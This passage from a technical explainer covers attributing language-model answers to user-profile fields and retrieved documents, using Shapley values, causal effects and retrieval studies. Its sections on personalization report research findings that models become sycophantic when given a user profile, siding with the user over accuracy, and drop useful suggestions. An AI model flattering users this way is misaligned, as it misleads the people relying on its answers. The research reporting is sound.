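The persona adds 3 when only the price is present, takes away 3 when only the time is present, and otherwise changes nothing. Its leave-one-out effect, Shapley value and equal-weight linear coefficient are all exactly 0. But if we keep the persona in every prompt and score only the price and the time, they get 6 and −6, and without the persona they get 3 and −3. Running the explanation twice, with and without the profile, therefore reveals an influence that a single run hides. (Interaction indices, which score pairs of features, are another way to find it.)

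Mohammadi measures something similar by fitting a regression to each model's answers to the sixteen flight questions and calculating how much extra fare the model would accept to save an hour. For Gemma 4 12B, the figure is $50.83 without a persona, $52.42 for the plain consumer and $24.83 for the budget-conscious one. These figures describe the budget-conscious persona's effect much more clearly than its 12.6% of the credit. They may also explain why the plain consumer had such a visible effect in the main example. Flight B saves three hours for an extra $150, or $50 an hour, which is very near the point where this model is equally likely to choose either flight.

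We shouldn't make too much of the 1%. Across all sixteen flight questions, the plain consumer's median share for Gemma 4 12B was 4.2%, so the share in the main example is fairly low, though about a quarter of the questions had a share that was about as low or lower. The probability of 0.915 comes from a prompt without a system message, while the word game leaves a system message made of underscores, so the two figures rest on different removal rules. Five blank lines also moved the same model's answer to the same question almost as far as the persona did. Mohammadi's experiment doesn't include a system message on an unrelated subject for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the effect depends on the word "consumer" and how much on having any system message.

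These personas also describe respondents the model should imitate ("You are a consumer"), whereas a user profile describes the person it is helping ("takes lithium"). The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to personal assistants, but the arithmetic of sharing and cancelling credit applies to any feature.

### Swapping and inverting the profile

Experiments that change the whole profile avoid the problem of dividing credit. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with no user information, with a profile, with memories retrieved from past conversations, and with both. These are the four coalitions of two features, the profile and the retrieved memories. One outcome was sycophancy, here meaning siding with the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. A language model rated the answers for sycophancy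 from 1 (most sycophantic) to 5 (least), and human checkers accepted about 85% of these ratings.

In a regression on 800 ratings, the profile alone changed the rating by −2.08, the memories alone by −0.56, and both together by −2.31. The Shapley values implied by these figures are about −1.92 for the profile and −0.40 for the memories. With only two features, it's easier to just read the three original numbers. (When both are present, the system also uses the profile to search the memories, so some of the profile's effect may pass through retrieval.)

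The researchers then inverted the preference stated in the profile, so that a user who had favored one side of a question now favored the other. The model's answer also flipped in 94.8% of cases. This is strong evidence that the stated preference determines which side the model takes. The 94.8% rate probably doesn't apply to everyday questions, because this part of the study concentrated on questions that had already produced sycophantic answers.

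Another test seems to point the other way. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 questions with sycophantic answers and repeated each one under 20 personalization conditions. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three quarters of the profiles led to sycophancy. Only 5.5% of the cases were profile-specific, meaning that at most a quarter of the profiles led to sycophancy. The two results are compatible if the model tends to agree with any user, so that the stated preference affects the direction of the bias but rarely whether the answer is biased.

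The measured influence of a profile depends on the reference prompt, as in the swap from lithium to warfarin. If the model tends to flatter any user whose profile it sees, deleting the profile shows a large effect. Swapping in another user's profile and rating both answers for sycophancy may show almost none, because the model flatters both users.

A profile can change a model's answers without leaving much trace in their wording, so reading the answers can't replace such comparisons. With a profile, GPT-5.4-mini's resistance to sycophancy fell from 99.5% to 64.6%. But when a language model judged whether the sycophancy in each answer came from specific details of the profile, the average score was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

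A profile can also cause a model to omit useful suggestions. Wang and colleagues collected the useful suggestions for each of 100 requests for advice, then measured what share of those useful to a given user the model offered. GPT-5.4-mini offered 86.5% without a profile and 46.9% with one. The log-probability of the recorded answer is badly suited to detecting these omissions, since a missing suggestion has no tokens to score. We would have to sample answers with and without the profile and compare what they contain.

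### Questions that have one right answer

An answer that changes with the user's profile isn't always wrong. A vegetarian, for example, should get different recipes. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoid this ambiguity about whether a change is a mistake by asking about people other than the user. One question is what Kevin is most likely to feel when he unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted. The correct answer is joy, no matter who the user is. The researchers also dropped nine questions after annotators judged that the answer might reasonably vary with a person's background.

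They gave 15 models these questions without a profile, with the profiles of privileged users, and with disadvantaged versions of the same profiles. For 11 models, accuracy changed significantly under both kinds of profile. The changes vary so much in size that the number of affected models alone is not very informative.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.91% | 80.10% | 77.37% |
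| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.85% | 64.91% | 62.24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.85% | 81.62% | 76.57% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.64% | 69.92% | 69.49% |
| Phi-4-mini | 54.55% | 54.08% | 54.23% |

All five of these models are among the 11, although Phi-4-mini changed by less than half a percentage point and GPT-OSS 20B improved. For Claude and Llama, adding any profile reduced performance much more than switching from a privileged user to a disadvantaged one. For DeepSeek-R1, the switch had the larger effect. These models are fairly old, so the effects may differ in size for current ones.

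Accuracy can also stay the same when answers change, because a new mistake on one question may cancel a new correct answer on another. Fang and colleagues therefore also report the flip rate, which is the share of answers that differ from those given without a profile. This rate was higher for disadvantaged profiles.

To separate the effects of individual traits, the researchers built 81 profiles from every combination of three ages, three genders, three religions and three ethnicities, then fitted a regression with a coefficient for each trait. The regression works like LIME's surrogate model, except that trait values are swapped instead of deleted and it covers many questions at once. The biases differed in direction between models. DeepSeek-R1 did better for Christian users than for Muslim users, while Qwen3 4B did much better for Muslim and non-binary users.

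### Testing one stored fact on several questions

A profile field stays in storage and may affect the answers to thousands of later questions, so its score for the ibuprofen question isn't enough to decide whether to keep it.

*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses leave-one-out comparisons to make this decision. In its example, a user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague. The system stores "user is strictly vegetarian", and weeks later it refuses to recommend a steakhouse for the user's own birthday. For each candidate memory, ConMem writes three questions: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where using it would be risky. For "takes lithium", these might be a question about ibuprofen, a question about converting miles to kilometers, and a question about whether the user's mother can take ibuprofen.

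The model answers each question with and without the memory. One language model picks the better answer without being told which one used the memory, and another, the auditor, checks whether the memory caused the difference. The results add up to a score that determines whether the memory is stored.

ConMem made the right decision on 75.16% of 1,079 memories that users had marked as worth storing or not. Without the auditor, accuracy fell to 55.05%. This drop is good evidence that comparing free-text answers with and without a memory requires some check on what changed. Two answers can differ in quality for reasons unrelated to the memory, and a simple preference between them counts all those differences. The overall accuracy is less impressive, because storing every memory would have been right 72.2% of the time. ConMem rejected only 39% of the memories that users didn't want kept.

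Even without the rest of ConMem, its question where the memory should make no difference is worth using, because models are poor at recognizing this case. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave four models a question and one stored preference, and asked whether the preference should be ignored, considered or followed. When the right choice was to ignore it, the models chose correctly 6% to 38% of the time, compared with 86% for people. GPT-5 was correct 12% of the time. But a multiple-choice test measures how a model judges a preference, which may differ from how it uses the preference when answering. To measure use, we still have to compare the model's answers with and without the preference.

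### SHAP on a model of the answers

SHAP can also give a global summary of how a profile field changes many answers. We have the language model answer several hundred questions, with "likes short answers" in the profile for a randomly chosen half of them. We measure each answer's length, average sentence length, reading level and number of hedges such as "may". Then we train a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from these measurements whether the field was in the prompt. We run SHAP on the forest and average the absolute values of each measurement's SHAP scores over all the answers.

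The result is a ranking of the measurements, perhaps with length at the top. The ranking explains the forest's predictions, not the language model's behavior, because SHAP divides the forest's prediction among the measurements. To compute the scores, SHAP changes the measurements and looks at how the forest's output changes, without running the language model or removing any profile field.

If a profile field cuts the typical answer from 120 words and nine sentences to 40 words and three sentences, word count and sentence count identify the profile equally well. One random forest may rely mostly on word count, while another, trained on the same answers with a different random seed, relies on sentence count. Their SHAP scores will differ even though the answers are identical. If the field also makes the language model leave out a safety warning, the scores can't show this unless warnings were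 also measured.

Because we assigned the field at random, the average difference between the two groups of answers measures its causal effect. Comparing the averages (80 fewer words) shows this effect more clearly than the forest does. The forest is useful for searching dozens of measurements for patterns that someone can then test directly.

We can also reverse the setup and train a forest to predict the length of an answer from the profile fields. The SHAP scores are then assigned to profile fields, but they still divide up the forest's prediction. If the forest accounts for only 30% of the variation in length, its scores may be a poor guide to the language model even if they are exact. Kernel SHAP on the prompt also uses a surrogate, but when all coalitions are included, it returns the language model's own Shapley values.

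### Traits inferred from wording

Even perfectly accurate scores for every profile field would not measure what the model infers about the user from the question. Suppose someone writes, "My psychiatrist checks my lithium level every three months. Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" The model can now answer without K, which gets a score near zero because the question reveals the same fact, just as documents A and B both contain the warning.

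The question can reveal the same information as the profile, and it stays in every prompt, including the reference prompt. The effect of anything the model infers from the question alone is therefore already in the reference value and is not included in any of the scores. A person could delete their whole profile and still receive an answer tailored to the age, education or health that the model infers from their question.

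The model can make this inference without a stated fact. In one version of their test, Feng and colleagues replace the stored preferences with conversations that only imply them. Spelling, dialect and slang may also suggest where a user lives or how old they are. Even a change made to the prompt for another purpose can alter what the model infers. Mohammadi cites work by Gui and Toubia, who explain that changing a price in a prompt can affect inferences about things the prompt never mentions.

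If the clue is a phrase, we can make that phrase a feature and remove it. A dialect is spread over the whole question, so we have to rewrite the question in another dialect and compare the answers. The rewrite will also change other things, and Mohammadi's edits show that even harmless rewording can change an answer a lot. A fair test would therefore include several rewrites that keep the dialect, and would attribute an effect to the dialect only if changing it alters the answer clearly more than those rewrites do.

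## What if the profile also decides which documents are retrieved?

In the examples so far, removing a profile field left the documents unchanged. But some systems also use the profile to retrieve documents, so a field can affect the answer both through the prompt and through the choice of documents. If we delete the field from the prompt but keep the same documents, we measure only its effect through the prompt.

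*ClusterRAG* (Nkhata, Oyshi and colleagues, 2026) groups users by the documents in their profiles. It retrieves text from the profiles of similar users as well as from the user's own, so editing one profile could change which other people's documents the model sees. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026) trains a model to search the profile while reasoning about the question, which makes the profile's influence through retrieval even harder to follow.

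### A country field

Suppose the profile in the ibuprofen example has a second field, R, which gives the user's country. The retriever adds the country to its search and finds A and B, two national leaflets that warn against taking ibuprofen with lithium. Without R, it finds two general leaflets that don't mention lithium.

If we delete R from the prompt but keep A and B, the value stays at 4. If we also rerun the search without R, the general leaflets replace A and B, and the value falls to 1, which is the value with K ("takes lithium") alone. The direct effect of R is therefore 0 and its total effect is 3.

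To define these effects for any field i, let P be the full profile, D(P) the documents the search returns for it, and v(P, D(P)) the value of the resulting prompt.

$$\text{direct effect} = v(P, D(P)) - v(P \setminus \{i\}, D(P))$$

$$\text{total effect} = v(P, D(P)) - v(P \setminus \{i\}, D(P \setminus \{i\}))$$

The retrieval-mediated effect is the total effect minus the direct effect, here 3. We can measure all three in three steps:

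1. Run the full system, and save the documents and the recorded answer.
2. Delete the field from the prompt, keep the saved documents, and compute the value of the recorded answer. The drop since step 1 is the direct effect.
3. Delete the field from the search as well, put the new documents in the prompt, and compute the value again. The drop since step 1 is the total effect, and the drop since step 2 is the retrieval-mediated effect.

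For ten profile fields, this takes 21 model runs and 11 searches. The document collection has to stay the same throughout, or an update could look like an effect of the profile. The choice of value function also matters more here. If the recorded answer names leaflet A, the answer's log-probability will fall when the search returns a different leaflet, even one with the same warning. Checking whether newly generated answers still advise against ibuprofen avoids this problem.

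A user who asks what would happen if they deleted their country from the profile needs the total effect. The direct effect is useful to an engineer checking whether the model treats people from different countries differently when it reads the same documents. If we swap R for another country instead of deleting it, and that country's leaflets carry the same warning, even the total effect may be 0.

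### When the two routes depend on each other

R is an easy case because the model doesn't use it once it has the documents, but K is harder. Suppose the search also uses K and, without it, returns leaflets that don't mention lithium. The table gives the value for each combination of search and prompt, with the other field present throughout.

| Field used in the search | Field shown in the prompt | Value when the field is R | Value when the field is K |
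|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 4 | 4 |
| yes | no | 4 | 0 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| no | no | 1 | 0 |

K's total effect is 4. With A and B in the prompt, K's direct effect is 4, so none of the total is attributed to retrieval. But with the general leaflets in the prompt, showing K adds only 1, and using it in the search adds the other 3. Those 3 units depend on both showing K and using it in the search, because the warnings add nothing when K isn't in the prompt.

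*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives a medical example of the same problem. A patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if we hold aspirin at the level the patient takes without the drug, which is zero, but it does have a direct effect if we give the patient aspirin either way. Pearl calls the first a natural direct effect and the second a controlled direct effect. The definition above is a controlled direct effect because it holds the documents at those the full system retrieved. K's natural direct effect is 1. Anyone who reports a direct effect should therefore say which documents they held fixed.

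Natural effects are difficult to measure in people because nobody can be both treated and untreated. They are much easier to measure in a retrieval system, because we can save the documents retrieved with and without the profile, then run the model on every combination of profile and documents.

The two routes can also have opposite effects. Pearl gives the example of a contraceptive pill that is suspected of causing blood clots but also prevents pregnancy, which can lead to clots. Similarly, the profile field "works as a nurse" might make a model less cautious but also lead the retriever to professional guidelines with stronger warnings. The total effect could then be 0 even though both routes influence the answer.

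### Causal Shapley values

To divide credit among profile fields and documents in one list, we have to decide what it means for a document to be missing. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the value of a coalition S as

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)].$$

The "do" means that someone actively sets the features in S to their actual values. The remaining features then take whatever values follow from their causes, and the formula averages the model's output over them. In a retrieval system, this means that when a document is missing from S, the search runs with the profile fields in S and its results replace that document.

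We keep K in every search and prompt, and treat A and B as one feature. With neither R nor A and B in the coalition, the search returns the general leaflets and the value is 1. With R alone, the search finds A and B, so the value is 4. It is also 4 if we put A and B in the prompt ourselves, with or without R. Whichever feature comes first adds 3 and the other adds 0, so each has a causal Shapley value of 1.5.

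Heskes and colleagues also split each feature's credit into a direct and an indirect part. When a field joins the coalition, we first show it to the model but keep the documents found without it. The change in value is the direct part. We then let the search use the field, and any further change is the indirect part. All of R's 1.5 is indirect. With R present throughout, K gets 2.5 directly and 1.5 indirectly, while the documents get 0. Ordinary Shapley values also give K 2.5 but assign the other 1.5 to the documents. The causal version moves that credit to K because K led the search to those documents.

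In an experiment on bicycle rentals, Heskes and colleagues compared two days at about 13°C, one in October and one in December, with similar predicted rentals. Ordinary Shapley values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, because season affects temperature, so they differed between the cool autumn day and the mild winter one. Researchers disagree about whether such scores should follow causes outside the model, but in a retrieval system the search is part of what we want to explain.

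### Asymmetric Shapley values

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) uses causal knowledge to restrict the orders in which features can be added. The method drops the symmetry requirement, but its scores still add up to the right total. One version puts causes before their effects, which favors root causes. Another puts effects first, so a cause gets credit only for what it adds to them. The three methods divide R's total effect as follows.

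| Method | Score of R | Score of the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley, with general leaflets in place of missing documents | 0 | 3 |
| Causal Shapley | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric, R first | 3 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, documents first | 0 | 3 |

Putting the documents first can test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated a university that admitted 62% of men and 38% of women only because more women applied to a competitive department. When they placed department before gender, gender scored zero. Gender no longer scored zero when they added unrecorded referrals that favored men.

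For a country field, a score of zero in this test would mean that the model uses the country only through its effect on the documents. Users in some countries could still get worse advice, and the answers may even be dangerous if a country's leaflets omit the lithium warning. The test assumes that differences caused by the documents are acceptable, and someone has to check that assumption separately.

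Asymmetric values are also sensitive to mistakes about the causal order. Heskes and colleagues give an example in which two independent features together determine an output and each has a Shapley value of 1/4. If we declare that one comes before the other, their scores become 0 and 1/2. The same can happen in the original ibuprofen example, where the search doesn't use K. If someone wrongly puts K before the pooled documents, K's score falls from 2.5 to 1 and the documents' score rises from 1.5 to 3.

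### What the methods need

For tabular data, causal Shapley values require a partial causal order, a judgment about whether related features affect each other or share a hidden cause, and enough data to estimate the missing values. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, relies on users to supply this causal information and leaves both the causal and asymmetric options off by default.

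The operator of a retrieval system knows the main order of events, because the search comes before the answer, and can run the search to see which documents a given profile retrieves. But exact Shapley values for ten profile fields require up to 1,024 searches, plus the model runs. If documents A and B are separate features, the operator also needs a rule for what accompanies A in the prompt when B is missing. Outsiders can do much less. A user of a commercial assistant may be able to edit their profile and ask again, which tests the total effect, but usually can't hold the documents fixed.

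Splitting the documents into more features also shifts credit here, this time away from R. If A and B are separate features and the search fills any empty place, then R, A and B each get 1. With ten interchangeable leaflets, R would get only 3/11, or about 0.27, although its total effect is still 3. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) objects to causal Shapley values for this reason and assigns credit to the links between features instead. In the country example, the links from R to the documents and from the documents to the answer each get 3, while the direct link from R to the answer gets 0. The first two links are successive parts of the same route, so neither score reduces the other.

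Their method needs a complete causal graph. For health data, they had to draw one that they describe as oversimplified. A retrieval system is a better fit, since its designers know which parts feed into which. Scores for links seem to show where a profile field had its influence more clearly than causal or asymmetric scores for features do.

### Explaining the retriever and the model separately

Most published work explains the search and the answer as separate steps. In *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems* (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means retrieving documents before answering), Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues (2025) use leave-one-out for both. For the retriever, they delete one word of a document at a time and measure how much its similarity to the question changes. For the language model, they delete one sentence of the prompt at a time and compare the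 new answer with the original. The sentence scores agreed fairly well with the parts that users had marked as important (an F1 score of 76.9%), but this doesn't measure whether the scores are faithful to the model. The retriever test changes only the documents, so it can't show what a profile field contributed to the search.

Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, go further and compare retrieval with generation. Their framework, RAG-E, explains the retriever with integrated gradients, a method that uses the model's internals. The method starts from a neutral text, with each ordinary token replaced by a token for unknown words, and moves to the real text in 100 small steps. At each step, the gradient shows how much each token raises the similarity between question and document. The token scores add up to approximately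 the total change in similarity. In a test that masked tokens in order of their scores, integrated gradients did only slightly better than LIME, at 0.50 against 0.49 for one retriever and 0.73 against 0.69 for the other.

RAG-E explains the language model by estimating a Shapley value for each document's effect on each token of the recorded answer. With ten documents, it uses 100 altered prompts, fits Kernel SHAP to 200 different samples of those prompts, and averages the results.

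RAG-E then measures whether the model used the documents that the retriever ranked highest. It counts a document as used if it receives more than 1.5 times an equal share of the positive credit, so more than 15% when there are ten documents. The agreement score, WARG, is

$$\text{WARG} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{used}} - \bar r_{\text{unused}}}{\bar r_{\text{top}} - \bar r_{\text{rest}}},$$

where the numerator is the difference between the average retriever scores of used and unused documents. The denominator is the largest difference possible with the same number of used documents. Suppose ten documents have retriever scores of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and the model uses the first and fourth. The used documents average 8.5 and the others 4.75, a difference of 3.75. Using the top two would have given 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, so WARG is 0.75. A score of 1 means full agreement, and the lowest possible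 score is −1.

The researchers tested two retrievers and three language models on three sets of questions, with ten documents per question. They counted how often the retriever's top-ranked document was missing from the model's top three, and vice versa.

| Questions | Retriever's first choice not in the model's top three | Model's top document not in the retriever's top three |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about people and works) | 40.5–77.5% | 31.5–83.0% |
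| TREC CAsT (conversational search) | 32.0–47.0% | 30.0–48.0% |
| QAMPARI (questions with several answers) | 16.0–41.0% | 15.0–44.0% |

Two unrelated rankings of ten documents would give 70% in both columns, so some combinations on PopQA agreed no better than chance. Poor retrieval was not the main cause, because the retrievers' top-ranked document was relevant for at least 82% of the PopQA questions. The term "wasted retrieval", which Randl and colleagues use for the first kind of mismatch, is too strong because a useful passage can score low when another passage duplicates it.

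WARG was also related to accuracy. Answers containing a correct label were more than twice as likely to have a high WARG as a low one on PopQA, and more than four times as likely on QAMPARI. Easy questions could produce both good agreement and correct answers, so this doesn't show that improving the agreement would improve the answers.

RAG-E has no user profile. We could apply integrated gradients to a search that includes R, and R might well score highly, because both retrievers relied heavily on nouns and names. But we can't multiply R's retriever score by the documents' Shapley values to get its effect through retrieval, because a search has a cutoff. Suppose A and B both have a similarity of 0.80 and the best general leaflet has 0.60. If removing R lowers A and B to 0.65, they stay in the prompt and that effect is 0. If it lowers them to 0.55, both drop out and the effect is 3. We can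 measure the effect directly by running the search again without R.

No published study seems to score profile fields and retrieved documents together and rerun the search when a field is missing. Sudhi et al. and Randl et al. don't include a profile, and Patel et al.'s MaxShapley scores only the retrieved sources. It is therefore unknown how much of a profile's influence in real assistants comes from its effect on which documents are retrieved.

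## Why can a document that supports the answer get a low score?

A document can contain the exact fact in the answer and still score close to zero. This can happen when another document contains the same fact, when the document helps only in combination with another one, or when the model could have given the fact without any documents. Randl and colleagues count a document as unused if its share of the credit is low, so they can count a document that supports the answer as unused.

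### Repeated facts

In the ibuprofen example, removing both documents A and B lowers the value by 3, but each has a leave-one-out effect of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.5. Each document looks less important as more documents state the same fact. With ten documents that all contain the warning, each would have a Shapley value of about 0.03.

Nematov and colleagues tested this with questions about invented people and places, which the model couldn't have learned about in training. They made 20 question sets for each of three scenarios, with ten documents per question. In the redundancy scenario, two near-duplicates each answered the question. The researchers put the duplicates first, scored the documents for Mistral 7B, then swapped the duplicates and repeated the scoring. Whichever duplicate came first got the higher score.

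They call this a position bias, but their published example suggests a more specific explanation. One document describes a greeting as "touching elbows", and the other calls it an "elbow-touch greeting". The model's answer used the wording of whichever document came first, and the value function was the log-probability of that exact answer. The first document therefore made the recorded wording more likely, although either document alone could have supplied the fact.

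Real documents often repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of questions about long documents with text, tables and charts. In a test sample from the first set, 19.5% of the questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the place the dataset's annotators had marked. In this sample and a smaller one combined, the share was 54% for financial reports, which often give the same figure in several statements, and 4% for tutorial slides. In the second set, where a retriever had chosen the candidate passages, an unmarked passage was enough to establish a required fact in 28% of the questions. A language model searched for the copies, and the human reviewers who checked a sample mostly found copies it had missed, so the true rates are probably higher.

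Yuan and colleagues then covered the marked place and asked four models the same questions again. They looked at questions that a model had answered correctly and whose fact also appeared elsewhere in the input. For these, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when the researchers covered every known copy of the fact. Someone who removed only one passage would therefore often conclude, wrongly, that the answer didn't depend on the fact. Each model had only 25 to 32 such questions, so the percentages are rough, but the difference was large for all four.

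They also ran ContextCite on one of the models. When a fact had copies, the marked passage got about a third of the score of a marked passage that was the only source. All the copies together scored about as much as a single unrepeated passage, so the credit was divided among them.

Repeated facts can also distort the benchmarks that researchers use to compare methods. One benchmark, DocAttriBench, hides each element of a page separately, marks the one whose removal makes the answer least likely, and filters out ambiguous cases. Among the single-page questions that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, it kept 68% of those without a repeated fact (78 of 115) but 37% of those with one (11 of 30). They describe this as an association because they didn't have the filter's logs. If the filter caused this difference, the benchmark leaves out many of the questions where removing one passage is most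 misleading, so methods that remove one passage at a time will look better on it than they should.

The obvious remedy is to remove all copies of a fact together, which requires finding them first. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact, searched for passages that might repeat it, and asked the model to verify each one. Covering the verified copies closed 78% of the gap between covering only the marked place and covering every annotated copy. A simpler method, which covered every passage containing a key number or phrase, removed the answers at least as well. However, it covered three times the area, and only 27% of the extra passages were real copies.

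Removing all copies of a fact together shows whether the answer depends on that fact, but not which copy the model used. If documents A and B contain the same warning, removing either or both can give the same results whether the model relied on A or B.

### Questions that need two documents

Documents can also add different information. Nematov and colleagues call two documents complementary if each supplies a separate part of the answer, such as when each gives a different person's job. They call them synergistic if they are useful only together, such as when one names the capital of an invented country and the other gives the weather in that city. The table shows invented values for two documents in each scenario.

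| Documents in the prompt | Duplicates | Complementary | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A, B | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| **Shapley value of each** | **1.5** | **3** | **3** |
| **Leave-one-out effect of each** | **0** | **3** | **6** |

The complementary and synergistic documents have the same Shapley values, although A alone is worth half the total when the documents are complementary and nothing when they are synergistic. Nematov and colleagues say that we can't use document values to tell complementary documents from duplicates. This is true of the values of single documents, which are 3 in both columns, but the value of the pair differs.

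In the complementarity scenario, all methods correctly identified both documents, but the published example is weak evidence. The question is what the two functions of a magic loom are, and the recorded answer is only that the loom "performs two functions". The answer doesn't include either function, so it's unclear what the documents contributed.

In the synergy scenario, every method scored the document that states the final answer higher than the one that supplies the first step. Swapping the documents made no difference, and the average scores followed the same pattern on all three models. The values in the table can't produce this result, because if neither document raised the value alone, the symmetry requirement would give them equal Shapley values. The document with the final answer must therefore have raised the value more by itself.

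In one example, the question asks for the salary of the most popular actor on an invented planet. Document A identifies the most popular actor as Lyra Vael, and document B gives Lyra Vael's salary as about 50 million credits per project. Document B supplies both the name and the salary in the recorded answer. Even without A, the model can guess that the only salary in the prompt is the one the user wants. If A alone is worth 1, B alone is worth 5, and both together are worth 8, the Shapley values are 2 for A and 6 for B, and the leave-one-out effects are 3 for A and 7 for B.

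Nematov and colleagues say that an ideal method would give both documents high scores. Whether the lower score for A is a mistake depends on how the score is used. It fairly measures how much A raised the probability of the recorded words. But someone checking the answer needs A as much as B, because B doesn't establish who the most popular actor is.

A better test would make guessing harder, for instance by adding the salaries of several other actors. B alone would then help less in picking out the right salary, and the scores should become more equal.

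### Facts the model already knows

In the ibuprofen example, K alone is worth 1 because of knowledge in the model's weights. If the model knew the interaction well enough for K alone to be worth 4, adding either warning would never change the value. Leave-one-out, LIME and the Shapley value would then all give both documents 0, and K would get all 4 units. The model's weights would act like a duplicate of the warnings. Pooling A and B would still give them 0, and no removal rule can take out the copy in the weights.

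In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026), researchers deliberately gave models such knowledge by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on cybersecurity texts. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They then built 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six relevant passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts they had held out.

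They scored the passages before and after fine-tuning with ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM searches long prompts for influential passages, and TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the text. They compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings. With their settings, half of the measure depends on whether the top passage is the same, a quarter on the overlap between the top two, and so on.

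Agreement between the passage rankings before and after fine-tuning ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across the twelve combinations of method and model. This is low, since two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.32. Four combinations scored 0.36 or less, so their rankings before and after fine-tuning agreed little more than random rankings would.

The new knowledge may not have caused the change, because fine-tuning alters a model in many ways and the ranking of six similarly relevant passages may be unstable anyway. The sizes of the scores are better evidence. After fine-tuning, they fell for the three methods that measure changes in the answer's probability, as we would expect if the model needed the passages less. TokenShapley's scores barely changed, yet its rankings agreed at only 0.42 to 0.46, so something else probably contributed to the reordering.

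Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores can identify which passages contain facts the model already knows. They adapted each method to label passages as learned in fine-tuning or new, assuming that removing a passage with known facts has little effect. They used only questions that the model had learned to answer without any passages. The best method labeled 52% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

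The ibuprofen example shows why this is difficult. The table gives values for four versions of document A. Every prompt includes K, and document B contains a warning.

| What document A contains | Full prompt | Without A | Without documents | With only A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same warning as B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| nothing relevant | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| the same warning as B, which the model already knew | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
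| nothing relevant, but the model already knew B's warning | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The leave-one-out effect of A is 0 in every row. Two more runs, one without documents and one with only A, distinguish the duplicate from the irrelevant document in the first two rows. They also show whether the model needed any documents. But the last two rows are identical, so once the model knows the answer, no score based on these values can distinguish a correct warning from an irrelevant text, and someone has to read the document to tell which it is.

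The labels in the experiment were also imperfect. The models may have learned some of the facts in the texts held out of fine-tuning during their original training, and they may not have learned a usable fact from every passage used for fine-tuning. These problems would push the accuracy toward 50% even for a good method. Still, the experiment gives no evidence that a low score means the model already knew something.

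### Influence and support

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to attribute an answer to a source. Contributive attribution identifies sources that influenced the output, usually by estimating how the output would change without them. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support the output, as a citation should. We can test for support by checking whether the source contains the statement or a paraphrase of it, or whether a reader could infer the statement from the source.

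LIME, SHAP and leave-one-out scores are contributive, meaning they measure how much a document influenced the answer. A document that supports the answer can therefore get a low score if it had little influence. These scores can also be high for a document that doesn't support the answer. For example, a leaflet about the risks of lithium that never mentions ibuprofen might make the model more cautious, and so more likely to advise against ibuprofen. The leaflet would get a high score, but a user couldn't check the advice against it.

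Trinh and colleagues expect a faithful method to give a passage a consistent score whether or not the model has also learned the fact. This is hard to defend for a contributive score, which should fall if the model learned the fact during fine-tuning, because removing the passage then has less effect. The requirement makes more sense for corroborative attribution, because a document supports a statement equally well regardless of what the model has learned.

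In one example, a user asks about an old version of a programming library, and a retrieved page correctly explains that a certain function works in that version. The page gets a low score because the model already knew this. The low score is a practical concern because a system that hid low-scoring documents would remove the page the user needs to verify the answer.

A system that displays sources should therefore check support separately, and engineers can still use influence scores to find out what caused a bad answer. Checking support takes about one extra model call per claim-document pair, and the checks can be wrong. Yuan and colleagues asked two small open models whether a passage was enough to establish a given fact. Judged against human reviewers' labels, one model found 58% of the supporting passages, and 78% of the passages it accepted did support the fact. The other found 87%,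 but only 65% of the passages it accepted did. Larger models may do better.

### Interaction scores

If one number per document hides redundancy and synergy, we can also give a score to each pair. For features i and j and a coalition S of other features, the interaction is

$$I_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

This is what the two features add together minus what they add separately. It's negative for duplicates, positive for synergistic documents and zero for complementary ones. The Shapley interaction index averages it over all coalitions of the other features, with the weights

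$$\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}.$$

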